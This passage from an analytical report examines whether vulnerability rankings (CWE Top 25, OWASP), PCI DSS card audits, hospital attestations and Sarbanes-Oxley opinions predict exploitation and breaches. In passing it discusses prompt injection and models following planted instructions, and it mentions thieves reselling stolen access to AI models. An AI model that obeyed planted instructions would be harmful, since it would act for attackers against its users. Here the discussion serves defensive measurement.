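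MITRE has changed how it classifies vulnerability records. For the 2025 list, it sent 9,468 doubtful records back to the 281 organisations that had published them, and received corrections or confirmations for 2,459. It also used a language model to suggest more precise weakness types, and stopped forcing every record into a simplified set of 130 weaknesses. These changes make the counts more accurate, but they can also move a weakness up or down the list when the software hasn't changed. An AI list whose categories change between editions has the same problem.

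### Do the weakness lists match exploited flaws?

MITRE has compared its ranking with CISA's catalogue. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applied the Top 25 formula to 182 exploited flaws.

| Weakness | Rank among exploited flaws | Rank in the Top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | 1 | 9 |
| Use after free (a memory error) | 2 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write (a memory error) | 3 | 5 |
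| Missing authentication for a critical function | 4 | 21 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data (unpacking data an attacker has prepared) | 5 | 15 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) | 6 | 6 |
| Code injection | 7 | 10 |
| Authentication bypass by another route | 8 | Not listed |
| Heap-based buffer overflow (a memory error) | 9 | 16 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in other visitors' browsers) | 10 | 1 |

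Nine of the ten most commonly exploited weaknesses are in the Top 25, so the list covers them well. For the nine that appear in both rankings, however, Spearman's rho is −0.03, which indicates no agreement in order. The weaknesses ranked second, third and fourth in the Top 25 are not among the exploited ten.

Nine items are too few for a precise estimate, and selecting only the top of one ranking tends to weaken the correlation. The exploited ranking is also unstable below tenth place, where MITRE explains that a single record can change a weakness's rank. Even so, a company that fixed the Top 25 in order would reach missing authentication, the fourth-ranked exploited weakness, near the end.

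MITRE gives several possible reasons for the mismatch. Code-scanning tools find some weaknesses easily, which raises their frequency, and attackers prefer weaknesses that let them run their own code. Some attacks are also hard to detect. In cross-site request forgery, third in the Top 25, an attacker tricks a user into sending a valid request, so network monitoring may not flag it. A low rank among exploited flaws can therefore result from poor detection, as it can for prompt injection.

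The web Top 10 can be compared only roughly with CISA's catalogue, which also covers phones, routers and operating systems. Radboud University's slides, *OWASP Top Ten*, show that the 2025 list ranks broken access control first, cryptographic failures fourth and injection fifth. Three of the ten weaknesses in MITRE's exploited list, including the first, are forms of injection, and none concerns cryptography. OWASP's order therefore looks no better than the Top 25's as a guide to exploitation.

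*Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo, 2024) used a different method, and its results are more favourable to frequency. Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo estimated the probability that attackers would exploit at least one flaw of a given type within 30 days. They used EPSS scores to find the probability that each flaw would escape exploitation, multiplied these probabilities together, and subtracted the product from 1. For 100 flaws, each with a 1 per cent chance of being exploited, the result is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

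They did this weekly for 130 weakness types between April 2021 and March 2024. Only ten types had a 100 per cent probability of exploitation throughout, and about half fell below 90 per cent at some point. A type's number of flaws had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its average probability of exploitation.

Much of that correlation follows from arithmetic, so it is weaker support for ranking by frequency than it appears. Adding flaws can only raise the chance that attackers exploit at least one. With 300 flaws at 1 per cent each, that chance is 95 per cent, so the measure barely distinguishes between common weaknesses, which are the ones competing for places on a top-25 list. It also doesn't count attacks. Mell and colleagues conclude that frequency can't replace exploitation data. One weakness with 19 flaws had a higher average probability of exploitation than another with 97.

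Official descriptions often ignore this difference. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) describes the list as the most critical weaknesses that "adversaries exploit", although the list's formula contains no exploitation data. OWASP's announcement of the 2026 LLM list similarly presented vulnerability advisories as real-world incidents.

### What carries over to AI lists

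The older evidence applies almost directly to the ordinary software around a model. Servers, connectors and agent tools have versions, CVE entries and patches, so a company can check them against CISA's catalogue and EPSS. The high rank of missing authentication among exploited flaws is especially relevant because the thieves who resold access to other people's AI models also exploited missing authentication.

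Researchers have started to apply CWE to AI tools. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) uses it to assess servers that connect agents to outside tools, but found that CWE's field for likelihood of exploitation was empty for 305 (76.4 per cent) of the weaknesses it examined. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced that CWE 5.0, released in October, can record the stage of an AI system's development at which a weakness arises. That should improve classification, but it will not show which weaknesses attackers use.

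Flaws in the model itself are harder to fit into this system because EPSS and CISA's catalogue both depend on CVE identifiers. A model's general tendency to follow planted instructions usually has no identifier, and no single patch removes it. Retraining may make the model more resistant to many attacks without fully stopping any of them.

This also makes the two-by-two table difficult to fill in. Allodi and Massacci could count 48,322 flaws with no recorded attack. But for prompt injection, a researcher might count a malicious sentence and its many possible rewordings as one flaw or as a thousand, so specificity would depend mostly on that choice.

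Vulnerability categories are in one respect more useful to AI developers than to administrators who patch software. An administrator patches individual flaws, so knowing that cross-site scripting is common is little help in choosing between two updates. An AI developer can limit a whole group of attacks by removing one of an assistant's permissions, and a ranking of categories can guide that decision if it at least partly reflects what attackers do.

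Researchers could start to check experts' judgment with MITRE's ATLAS, which labels techniques used in real incidents as "realized". They could ask experts to rate every technique without seeing the labels, then count how many realized techniques the experts rated highly and how many of the others they rated low. ATLAS had 84 techniques in late 2025, so the results would be much less precise than those of the software studies, and techniques used without being detected would still count as unused. Even so, this would test the experts against attackers' behaviour more directly than OWASP's comparison with public records did.

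## Payment-card audits and breaches

The payment-card industry has collected records of both audits and breaches since the 2000s. Researchers need both to find out how much passing a test lowers the chance of a breach.

The industry's list is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A council set up by Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB maintains the standard, which applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Unlike an OWASP Top 10, it lists defences rather than weaknesses and is compulsory.

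### Who assesses, who pays and what follows a breach

The standard has twelve requirements, ranging from firewalls and anti-virus software to locked doors and a written security policy. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, count 79 narrower items under them.

How a merchant proves compliance depends on its size. Every merchant answers a questionnaire about its own security and passes a remote scan each quarter by a company the council has approved. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year must also have an on-site audit, in which an assessor examines configurations and interviews employees. Those with between one and six million may need one too. Most merchants are far smaller, so no assessor visits them.

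The merchant chooses the scanning company and pays for the scan. The approved scanners whose prices Rahaman and colleagues found charged between $250 and $2,995 a year. The merchant then sends the result to the bank that handles its card payments, and it needs a pass to keep its account there. A merchant that only wants the pass has little reason to pay more for a stricter scan.

After a breach, forensic investigators check which of the twelve requirements the company had in place and report the results to the card brands. Verizon (2011) explains that this review is not an official audit and neither upholds nor overrules the company's earlier certificate. The company may have to reimburse card issuers for replacing customers' cards.

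### Verizon's comparison of victims and clients

Verizon audits companies against the payment-card standard and also investigates breaches. Its first report on the subject, in 2010, compared about 200 assessments from 2008 and 2009 with Verizon's breach cases. Only 22 per cent of the audited companies were fully compliant at their first assessment, although the average company passed 81 per cent of the test procedures. Verizon concluded that breached organisations were 50 per cent less likely to be compliant than its ordinary clients.

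The comparison group consisted of clients that were working towards compliance but had not yet passed, according to Qualys' *Verizon 2010 PCI Compliance Report* (2010). So although the figure suggests that compliance halves the estimated chance of a breach, it provides little information about companies that already held a certificate.

The two groups also differ in size. Verizon assessed Fortune 500 and large multinational firms, according to its *Data Breaches Linked to Lack of PCI Standards Compliance* (2015), while its breach cases included many small shops, hotels and restaurants. Out-Law's *174 million records compromised in 855 data breach incidents last year* (2012) reports that 96 per cent of the 2011 victims who had to comply with the standard did not. According to Verizon, these victims tended to be small, and many had either not assessed themselves or failed to meet at least one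 requirement.

Breach records in the card industry depend less than most on what the breached companies notice. Banks can trace stolen cards to the shop where their owners had all used them, so a breach can be recorded even if the shop kept no logs. Outsiders discovered 86 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's 2010 data.

The table shows the percentage of companies that met each requirement, first among the 94 victims whose breaches Verizon investigated in 2010 and then among the audited clients from the first report.

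| Requirement | Victims | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maintain firewalls | 18 | 46 |
| 2. Change default passwords and settings | 33 | 48 |
| 3. Protect stored card data | 21 | 43 |
| 4. Encrypt card data in transit | 89 | 63 |
| 5. Use anti-virus software | 47 | 70 |
| 6. Develop and maintain secure systems | 19 | 48 |
| 7. Restrict access to those who need it | 33 | 69 |
| 8. Give each user a separate identity | 26 | 44 |
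| 9. Restrict physical access | 65 | 59 |
| 10. Track and monitor access | 11 | 39 |
| 11. Test security regularly | 19 | 38 |
| 12. Maintain a security policy | 16 | 44 |

Victims did worse than clients on ten of the twelve requirements. Professional Security reports the same count from Verizon's 2017 data. Victims did better on the other two, encryption in transit and physical access, which suggests the investigators did not simply mark everything more harshly.

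The sizes of the gaps are harder to explain by saying that the requirements prevent breaches. Verizon found that attackers had exploited default or guessable passwords in two thirds of intrusions, so if meeting the requirements prevented breaches, the gap for default passwords should be especially large. Yet it is 15 points, the smallest of the ten, and the next smallest is for separate user identities, which also concerns logins. The gap for a written policy is 28 points, although lacking a policy does not itself let an intruder in. A company without one is probably small or careless, so the table partly reflects company size and care.

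### What happened to the pass rate

Verizon's later reports focus on the interim assessment, made several months before the annual one. Nearly all the companies had passed a previous annual assessment, so the interim result shows whether they kept their defences in place. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) shows the share of fully compliant companies rising from 11.1 per cent in 2012 to 55.4 per cent in 2016. Verizon (2015) gave 11.1 per cent for 2013 and 7.5 per cent for 2012, so the exact dates are doubtful, but both editions show a steep rise.

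After this rise, the figure fell to 27.9 per cent in the 2020 edition, which used 2019 data, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. The newest full edition, Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, continues the series to 2023. It also gives the control gap, the average share of required controls that companies lacked.

| Year | Fully compliant | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
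| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The average company was missing a smaller share of its controls in 2023 than in 2016, but the share of companies with every control in place had fallen by about three quarters. A company loses full compliance if it misses even one control, so small lapses at many companies can sharply reduce the full-compliance rate. Verizon attributes the decline partly to a drop in assessment reports during the pandemic and partly to the work of moving to version 4.0 of the standard.

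The recent samples also seem to be small. The 2023 percentages for all twelve requirements are consistent with a sample of 63 companies, nine of them fully compliant, and the 2022 percentages are consistent with a sample of 34. Nine out of 63 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 25 per cent for the rate of full compliance. Earlier editions had far more data. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* describes a database that grew by about 400 assessment reports a year.

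### None of nearly 300

The strongest claim in the series is in the 2017 edition. Verizon had investigated nearly 300 payment-card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and none of the victims was fully compliant at the time.

Finding no compliant companies among 300 victims does not prove that the true share is zero. The largest share p that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

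which gives p ≈ 1 per cent. If more than 1 per cent of victims in general were compliant, a sample of 300 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of containing none.

This is far below every pass rate that Verizon has reported for its clients, and chance cannot explain the difference. If compliance had nothing to do with breaches, about 33 of the 300 victims would have been compliant at a pass rate of 11.1 per cent, and about 166 at 55.4 per cent.

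Lapses after an audit do not explain it either. In the 2015 edition, 28.6 per cent of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. This helps explain how a certified company can be out of compliance when it is attacked, but if compliance made no difference, about 86 in 300 victims would still have been compliant.

If 28.6 per cent of comparable companies are compliant at any moment, at most 1 per cent of victims are, and the protection compliance gives explains the whole gap, then a compliant company's risk of a breach is at most about one fortieth of a non-compliant company's. Verizon's 2010 figures imply a much smaller effect. If 22 per cent of clients and half that share of victims were compliant, a compliant company's risk would be a little under half of a non-compliant company's.

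The two findings are also hard to reconcile. In 2015 Verizon wrote that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over ten years had been compliant when they were breached. That period includes the cases behind the 2010 report, so those victims should have been 100 per cent less likely to be fully compliant, not 50 per cent. The 2010 figure probably measures something else, such as average compliance across the twelve requirements.

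### How much of the gap is measurement?

Verizon describes an assessment as typically taking a week or two and checking a sample of sites, devices and systems. A forensic team, by contrast, knows that something went wrong and searches for it.

Full compliance requires a company to meet every control, so a small difference in assessors' thoroughness has a large effect on the pass rate. In a hypothetical example, a standard has 200 controls, and ordinary assessors find each control missing in 0.5 per cent of companies. If the failures are independent, 37 per cent of companies pass. If a forensic team examined equally secure companies and found each control missing in 2 per cent of them, fewer than 2 per cent would pass.

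Hindsight can also affect how investigators judge compliance with particular requirements. Requirement 6 is to develop and maintain secure systems, and if an intruder broke in through a software flaw, an investigator could easily conclude that the company had failed to do this. Requirement 10 concerns monitoring, and eWeek reports that only 8.4 per cent of companies with a confirmed card breach had it in place. If thieves copied card numbers for months before a bank noticed, the monitoring will look inadequate no matter how the company had set it up.

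If investigators treat a breach as evidence that a requirement was not in place, the claim that no compliant company has been breached is true by definition and is not evidence that compliance prevents breaches. This circularity objection is weaker for requirements that leave little room for judgment, such as changing default passwords.

The standards council's defence rests on two reasonable points, but together they mean that almost no breach could count against the standard. Goodspeed (2017), in *Council CTO on Verizon's Payment Security Report*, asked the council's chief technology officer, Troy Leach, about the finding that no breached company was compliant. Leach replied that compliance confirms the state of a company's processes "for that moment in time", and that some breaches begin in systems nobody evaluated. Verizon had described one such case, in which assessors should have examined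 a wireless network but did not.

Verizon also has a commercial interest in the result, because a record of no breaches among compliant companies is good advertising for an assessor. *Beyond PCI*, a presentation by Breat, a Verizon consultant, puts the company's total at 20,000 compliance assessments since 2012. Verizon deserves some credit for also publishing how badly its clients maintain their defences, although that finding helps it sell year-round services.

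A fairly simple remedy for some of these problems is a case-control study, like the one Allodi and Massacci ran for software flaws. Forensic teams would review both breached companies and similar unbreached ones, using copies of each company's systems from before the breach date, without knowing which companies had been breached. If measurement explained the whole result, the teams would find fault with about 99 of every 100 unbreached companies.

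The council already collects data that would help. Mrotek's *Understanding Roles in a Breach Scenario* covers 49 card breaches reported in 2023. Investigators recorded whether each requirement was in place and, separately, whether it caused or contributed to the breach. This distinguishes a missing policy document from the weakness an attacker used. However, the presentation shows the answers only as bar charts without values, and it has no comparison group.

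### Companies certified before their breaches

Critics of the standard usually point to large companies that were certified when attackers broke in. Hannaford, a supermarket chain in the north-eastern United States, disclosed in March 2008 that thieves had taken about 4.2 million card numbers. It said it had met the standard. Heartland, a card-payment processor, passed an assessment in April 2008 and disclosed a much larger theft in January 2009. US prosecutors later charged members of one group with stealing more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland, Hannaford and other companies.

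Visa responded by removing Heartland from its list of compliant service providers in March 2009. That month, a Visa executive said no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon's later reports make the same argument using more cases.

Target, the American retail chain, passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013. Attackers began stealing card data from its tills about two months later and took the details of 40 million cards. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the breach to insecure practices in Target's internal networks.

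The certificates and Visa's claim can both be accurate. A certificate records that a company passed its last assessment, while Visa's claim concerns the state of every control on the day of the attack. But a bank or customer can see only the certificate, so the useful question for them is how often certified companies are breached. Removing a company from the list after a breach does not help answer it.

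Verizon's 2010 data give a better indication of that frequency than three famous cases can. Of the payment-card victims that year, 11 per cent (about 10 of the 94) had passed their most recent assessment within the previous twelve months, or said they had. Verizon adds that the share had been somewhat higher in earlier years, when its cases included more large companies. Certified companies were therefore a small but regular part of the caseload during a period in which Verizon counted no compliant victims.

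*PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches* (Weiss, 2015) quotes retail analyst Greg Buzek as saying that companies often held compliance letters produced just before thieves struck. Buzek gave no count, but his remark fits Verizon's figure.

### Six scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

Rahaman and colleagues avoided the problem of hindsight by testing the scanning services themselves. They built an online shop with 35 known security flaws, hired the services to inspect it, and recorded what each one found. They then fixed only what each service told them to and ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

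Of the 35 flaws, 29 were visible from outside. The council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 before passing, including flaws above a set CVSS severity score. The other six flaws, which no remote scan can detect, concerned how the shop stored data, such as keeping customers' card security codes. For a small merchant, the only check on these six is its own answers to the questionnaire.

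The researchers tested four approved services and two that sold scans without the council's approval. Two of the approved services used the same scanning system, so the table has five rows.

| Service | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Approved | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Approved, two services sharing one system | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
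| Not approved | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Every service eventually passed a shop that still had serious flaws. Even the best service left seven flaws, all of which the rules required the merchant to fix. Some services also found a flaw and passed the shop anyway. One such flaw, a database that anyone could reach over the internet, should have caused an automatic failure.

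Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive service used the same system as one costing a sixth as much, and the $250 service left fewer flaws than either. A customer who saw only the certificates could not have told which shop had 7 flaws and which had 25.

None of the six found the two places where the shop was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the database executes it. None noticed that customers' login details travelled unencrypted, either. Verizon's 2010 report ranked SQL injection second among the methods used to steal card data, at 24 per cent. Requirement 6 of the standard covers it, but the scan failed to test for it properly.

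To win approval, a scanning company pays a fee and passes a test in which it scans a test system under the council's supervision. The approved services left fewer flaws than the unapproved ones, so approval seems to be somewhat informative. But passing the council's test did not mean that a scanner would do well on a different one.

Rahaman and colleagues chose the services from 97 approved companies, partly for their good reputations and moderate prices, so the results may not represent the whole market. The tests date from 2019 or earlier, and scanners may have improved since. The study did not cover on-site audits, which might have caught some of the flaws the scanners missed.

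The second part of the study covered 1,203 live shopping sites. Because an aggressive scan could disrupt a working business, the researchers wrote a lighter tool with 17 tests. It found at least one violation of the standard on 94 per cent of the sites, and 86 per cent had a violation that should have kept them from passing.

These figures make the absence of compliant victims weaker evidence that compliance protects merchants. If 17 non-intrusive external tests can find a disqualifying fault on 86 per cent of shopping sites, an investigator with inside access would probably find one at nearly all of them. Suppose compliance offered no protection. If only 1 per cent of ordinary merchants could satisfy such an investigator, 300 victims would all be non-compliant about one time in 20. If 5 per cent could, that result would be practically impossible.

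The true figure for small merchants is unknown. Most of the gap between victims and clients probably comes from measurement and differences in company size. The requirements probably still give some protection, because several of them block methods that card thieves are known to use. The 2010 comparison is also weak, but the reduction of about half that it suggests is much more believable than a fortyfold one.

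### The standard

PCI DSS is a good list of what to defend against. Chuvakin (2010), in *Verizon PCI Report is Out*, quotes the finding that the ten leading methods of stealing card data all fall within the standard's scope. In 2011 Verizon estimated that simple and cheap measures would have prevented 63 per cent of the breaches it investigated, and that only 4 per cent needed difficult and expensive ones. This supports the argument for a short list of minimum defences, at least against the unambitious attackers responsible for most of the cases.

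Verizon criticised PCI DSS in the 2014 and 2015 editions of its report for relying too much on prevention and too little on detecting attacks and limiting the damage. It has always described the standard as a minimum. Attackers also adapt faster than a committee can revise its rules. Thieves now use malicious code in web pages to copy card numbers as customers type them. Version 4.0 of the standard, which took effect in 2024, requires merchants to keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages. Verizon gives 31 March 2025 as the deadline for meeting the updated standard.

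Canada's experience with chip cards, described in the 2015 edition, shows how far fraud can shift from one method to another. After banks introduced the cards in 2008, fraud with counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell, but fraud in which the thief never presents a card, mostly online, grew by more, so total losses did not fall. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as people shopped more online.

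Companies comply best with the requirement that needs the least continuing effort from them. In 2023, 90.5 per cent of Verizon's clients met the rule on encrypting data in transit, more than met any other rule. Verizon had earlier credited suppliers for building encryption into payment equipment, and a defence built into a product is less likely to lapse than one that employees must remember to maintain. Encryption in transit was not enough by itself to prevent breaches, since 89 per cent of the 2010 victims also complied with the rule.

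### The audit

Audits lead companies to fix security faults. Most of Verizon's clients failed their first assessment in 2008 and 2009 and had to correct the faults to pass. But the corrections lapse, as the theory of audit as a ritual predicts. Wade Baker, then Verizon's director of risk intelligence, told Prince (2010, *Verizon*) that companies "suck in their gut for inspection" and relax afterwards. Baker still thought the yearly effort was worthwhile, because security would get worse without it.

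Regular security testing had the lowest rate of full compliance of any requirement in every year from 2014 to 2023, and fewer than half of Verizon's clients met it in 2023. Security Management lists some of the reasons. Companies often leave the vulnerability scan until the month before a clean result is due, then find problems they cannot fix in time. Staff changes and old, unsupported equipment also make compliance harder.

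Audit quality also varies with the auditor. The scanner study shows this for the cheapest and most common kind of check. No comparable experiment exists for on-site audits, which are harder to study because a researcher would need either the auditing companies' cooperation or a convincing fake business for them to visit.

### The certificate

A certificate contains little information. SAP (2026) announces that its Open Payments Framework was verified as compliant with version 4.0.1 of the standard, and gives the signing date as 30 April 2026. A customer reading this in December can infer only that the product passed in the spring. Based on Verizon's figures for other companies, the chance that every control is still in place could be well under half.

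How much a certificate lowers the estimated chance of a breach depends on a simple comparison:

chance for a certified company = average chance × (certified share of victims ÷ certified share of all comparable companies)

In Verizon's 2010 data, 11 per cent of breached companies held a current certificate. If the average chance of a breach is 10 per cent a year and 11 per cent of comparable companies also held a current certificate, a certified company's chance would be 10 per cent too, so certification would not help predict breaches. With the same average, a certified company's chance would be 5 per cent if 22 per cent of comparable companies held a certificate, and 1.4 per cent if 80 per cent did.

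Verizon's reports do not include the second share for merchants of the same size as the victims. The banks that collect compliance results from merchants should be able to calculate it, and the card brands know which merchants were breached. Combining the two sets of records would show whether certified merchants are breached less often, without requiring investigators to judge who was actually compliant at the time of a breach.

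## Hospital, corporate and certification audits and breaches

Some studies of hospitals and listed companies include data on comparable organisations that were not breached, which Verizon's card-industry reports lack. Few of these studies record audits directly. Most use a proxy, such as the number of security products a hospital runs or its managers' opinion of their own compliance.

### Security technology in US hospitals

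In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, when hospitals were buying more security technology but still suffering breaches. The researchers suspected decoupling, meaning that some hospitals adopted the technology in earnest and others mainly for show. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, and matched the hospitals to 938 publicly reported breaches.

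No database records whether a hospital adopts technology for show, so Angst and colleagues inferred it using a growth mixture model, which groups hospitals by how their yearly chance of a breach changes over time. The model produced two groups. In one, the chance rose between 2005 and 2006 and then stayed roughly level. In the other, it climbed steeply, and by 2013 it was 37.8 percentage points higher than in the level group. The researchers concluded that hospitals in the level group had adopted technology in earnest and those in the climbing group for show.

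This is partly circular because the model used the hospitals' breaches to form the groups, so the climbing group's higher breach rate is not evidence that adopting for show causes breaches. The kinds of hospital in each group are better evidence. Six of the researchers' seven predictions about which hospitals would adopt for show were right. For example, hospitals in the climbing group tended to be smaller, older and run for profit. The exception was teaching hospitals, which were more likely to be in the level group. But small or for-profit hospitals differ from others in many ways unrelated to how sincerely they adopt technology.

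The climbing group must also have been small. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013. If the model fitted that year's data, a group with at least a 37.8 per cent chance of a breach could contain no more than about 320 hospitals. A few hospital chains could make up much of that group, because Angst and colleagues counted a breach of a chain as a breach at every hospital in it. This gave 515 cases up to 2010, whereas an earlier study using the same databases found 234 breached hospitals. The yearly totals rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007, which looks more like the result of breaches at a few large chains than at thousands of separate hospitals.

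The results for the technology itself are surprising. Across all hospitals, each additional technology went with about 40 per cent higher odds of a breach in 2005. The paper's explanation is that technology helps only hospitals that adopt it in earnest, but its own coefficients do not support this. In the level group, each additional technology changed the logarithm of the odds of a breach by

0.38 + 0.02t

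where t is the number of years since 2005. In the climbing group, the change was

−0.12 + 0.06t

By 2013 (t = 8), each additional technology was associated with 72 per cent higher odds of a breach in the level group and 43 per cent higher odds in the climbing group. Some of these coefficients are statistically uncertain, but in every year of the study the estimates were worse for the hospitals that supposedly used the technology properly.

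Security technology probably did not cause the breaches. Hospitals with more to protect may buy more of it, and Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new security systems could attract hackers. Better detection is another likely explanation. The paper cites an estimate that only one breach in ten comes to light, and a hospital with intrusion-detection software should notice more of its own. Angst and colleagues also compared purchases and breaches in different years to test whether hospitals were buying technology in response to breaches, and the results hardly changed.

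The study is often relevant to arguments about compliance theatre because it was designed to measure decoupling on a large scale. But it does not record whether any hospital passed an audit, and its evidence that some hospitals adopted technology for show is indirect.

### Compliance and attestation in hospitals

*The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011) used a December 2009 telephone survey of 250 US healthcare organisations. Managers rated their organisations' compliance with federal and state rules from one to seven and reported how many breaches they had suffered. The compliance rating had no significant relationship with breaches. Differences between compliance levels accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in security performance.

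Organisations with audit policies, such as regular reviews of how they shared patient data, rated their compliance with the two federal laws about 0.4 points higher but did not have significantly fewer breaches. Organisations with preventive policies, such as verifying patients' identities, had fewer breaches but did not rate themselves higher. Power's account of audit ritual would predict this pattern, but the evidence is thin. About 95 per cent of the organisations had the preventive policies, so the comparison depends on the few that did not, and the result changed sign in a second model that allowed the policies to interact.

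The later study, Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), also considered whether breaches affect compliance. It analysed 243 hospitals with equations that let breaches and compliance influence each other. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches lowered managers' view of their compliance, but compliance did not affect actual security. A simple comparison of such hospitals could therefore find more breaches among those reporting lower compliance, even if compliance gave no protection. Verizon's investigators, who assessed compliance after card breaches, could likewise have judged it more harshly because they knew of the breach.

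Both studies rely on managers' opinions. *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, by Kwon and Johnson, examined hospitals' attestations, which are closer to certificates. US hospitals could attest that they had reached Stage 1 of meaningful use, a federal standard that encouraged electronic health records and the protection of the data in them. The researchers matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, then compared how the number of breaches changed in each group.

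In an invented example, breaches fall from 4 to 2 per 100 hospitals among those that attest, and from 4 to 3 among the matched hospitals. The method attributes the difference between the two falls, 1 breach per 100 hospitals, to attestation. Subtracting one fall from the other removes any general decline in breaches and any permanent difference between the groups. A hospital that hired a good security manager in the same month it attested would still distort the result.

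The results varied by type of breach:

| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External | Fewer | No further improvement the following year |
| Internal and accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious | No link | No link |

The short-lived improvement against outsiders fits the pattern in Verizon's reports, where companies prepare for an assessment and then relax. Accidental breaches may have risen because employees struggled with new record systems, or because the hospitals began to notice mistakes they used to miss. A researcher who combined all breaches into one total, or followed the hospitals for only a few months, could easily have concluded that attestation was useless or harmful.

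### Sarbanes-Oxley reports and breaches at listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, requires listed companies to report on the internal controls behind their financial statements. Under section 302, managers give their own assessment, and section 404 adds a review by an outside auditor. The controls include computer security, because an intruder who can alter records can falsify the accounts.

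*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) compared these reports with breaches between 2005 and 2015. Of 3,398 companies on the two main US stock exchanges, 184 had publicly reported breaches, 213 in total. The main analysis covers only the breached companies, so it can show whether an auditor's opinion is associated with one type of breach more than another, but not whether companies with good opinions have fewer breaches.

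The paper claims that auditors had given adverse opinions in 100 per cent of payment-card breaches and about 33 per cent of breaches by insiders, but favourable opinions in 88 per cent of breaches involving portable devices. Westland appears to have read regression coefficients (−0.995, −0.33 and 0.88) as shares of companies. The coefficient of −0.995 means that a favourable opinion lowers the estimated probability of card fraud by 99.5 percentage points when the model's other variables are held constant, not that every victim had failed its audit.

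Even the card-fraud coefficient is fragile. The breach data include at most 12 such cases at listed companies. The coefficient for the managers' own assessment is almost the same size with the opposite sign, so the two nearly cancel out when managers and auditors both consider the controls effective. Westland tested four assessments against eight types of breach, which makes 32 results for each kind of system. Chance alone would make one or two of them statistically significant at the usual threshold, and two were, both for card fraud. The reports had almost no explanatory power for hacking and malware, the type of breach closest to what a red team tests.

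Westland uses a second model to estimate the time between breaches, and concludes that an adverse audit opinion raises the frequency of breaches by about 8.5 per cent. But the regression implies the opposite, because it associates a favourable opinion with a gap between breaches that is 175 days shorter, from a baseline of 2,048 days. The 95 per cent interval runs from 410 days shorter to 60 days longer. The paper's advice treats the 175-day decrease as an increase. The paper also says the model explains around two thirds of the variation, but the figure in the table is 0.66 per cent.

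The estimate of the financial benefit has a similar problem. Westland calculates that 175 extra days between breaches costing $100 million each would save $8.5 million a year. But one such breach every 2,048 days costs about $17.8 million a year, and one every 2,223 days costs about $16.4 million, so the saving is about $1.4 million. That is less than the $1.7 million an average company spends each year on complying with section 404, according to one estimate in the paper.

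The study is therefore very weak evidence that these audits predict breaches, and it is not good evidence that they don't. Section 404 auditors look mainly at things like revenue, tax and inventory, so a company could have sound accounts and a badly protected customer database.

An audit that nearly every company passes can reveal little about those that pass. The share of companies receiving adverse opinions fell from 16.9 per cent in 2004 to about 2 per cent by 2009. If the average chance of a breach is 10 per cent a year, and the 2 per cent of companies that fail are five times as likely to suffer one as those that pass, a company that passes still has a 9.3 per cent chance, even though the audit has identified some very risky companies. Westland suggests that adverse opinions may have fallen because controls improved or because companies became better at convincing their auditors.

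Outside auditors find problems that managers miss or leave out. Earlier research cited by Westland found that 90 per cent of companies whose auditors judged their controls ineffective had described their own controls as effective in the same period. This is a good reason to distrust self-assessments, such as the questionnaires that small card merchants fill in.

Auditors may have their own biases, however. *'Breaching' Auditor Judgments of Information Security Effectiveness* (Basoglu and D'Arcy, 2014) compares auditors' findings on computer security from the year before and the year after each of 242 breaches. In its preliminary results, the later findings tended to repeat the earlier ones, and more so when a breach had attracted many internet searches. The number of records lost made no detectable difference. Basoglu and D'Arcy suspect that auditors under public scrutiny repeat their previous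 opinion to defend it. The same pattern could appear without any bias if the companies' weaknesses persisted.

This complicates any study that matches audits with breaches by year, as Westland does, because the auditor may have written the opinion after the breach became public. Interviews in *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025) suggest that auditors who have seen a breach at one client pay more attention to cybersecurity at others. A red team that works for many companies could likewise use what it learns at one when testing the others, if its contract lets it test for more than a fixed list.

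### Basic precautions at Israeli companies

The best evidence that a list of precautions reduces attacks comes from a survey that involved no audit. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses answers that Israel's statistics office collected from businesses in 2020 and 2021. The survey was compulsory, and 81 per cent of the 2,500 selected companies responded. It asked companies which of 20 security precautions they used and whether they had had to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

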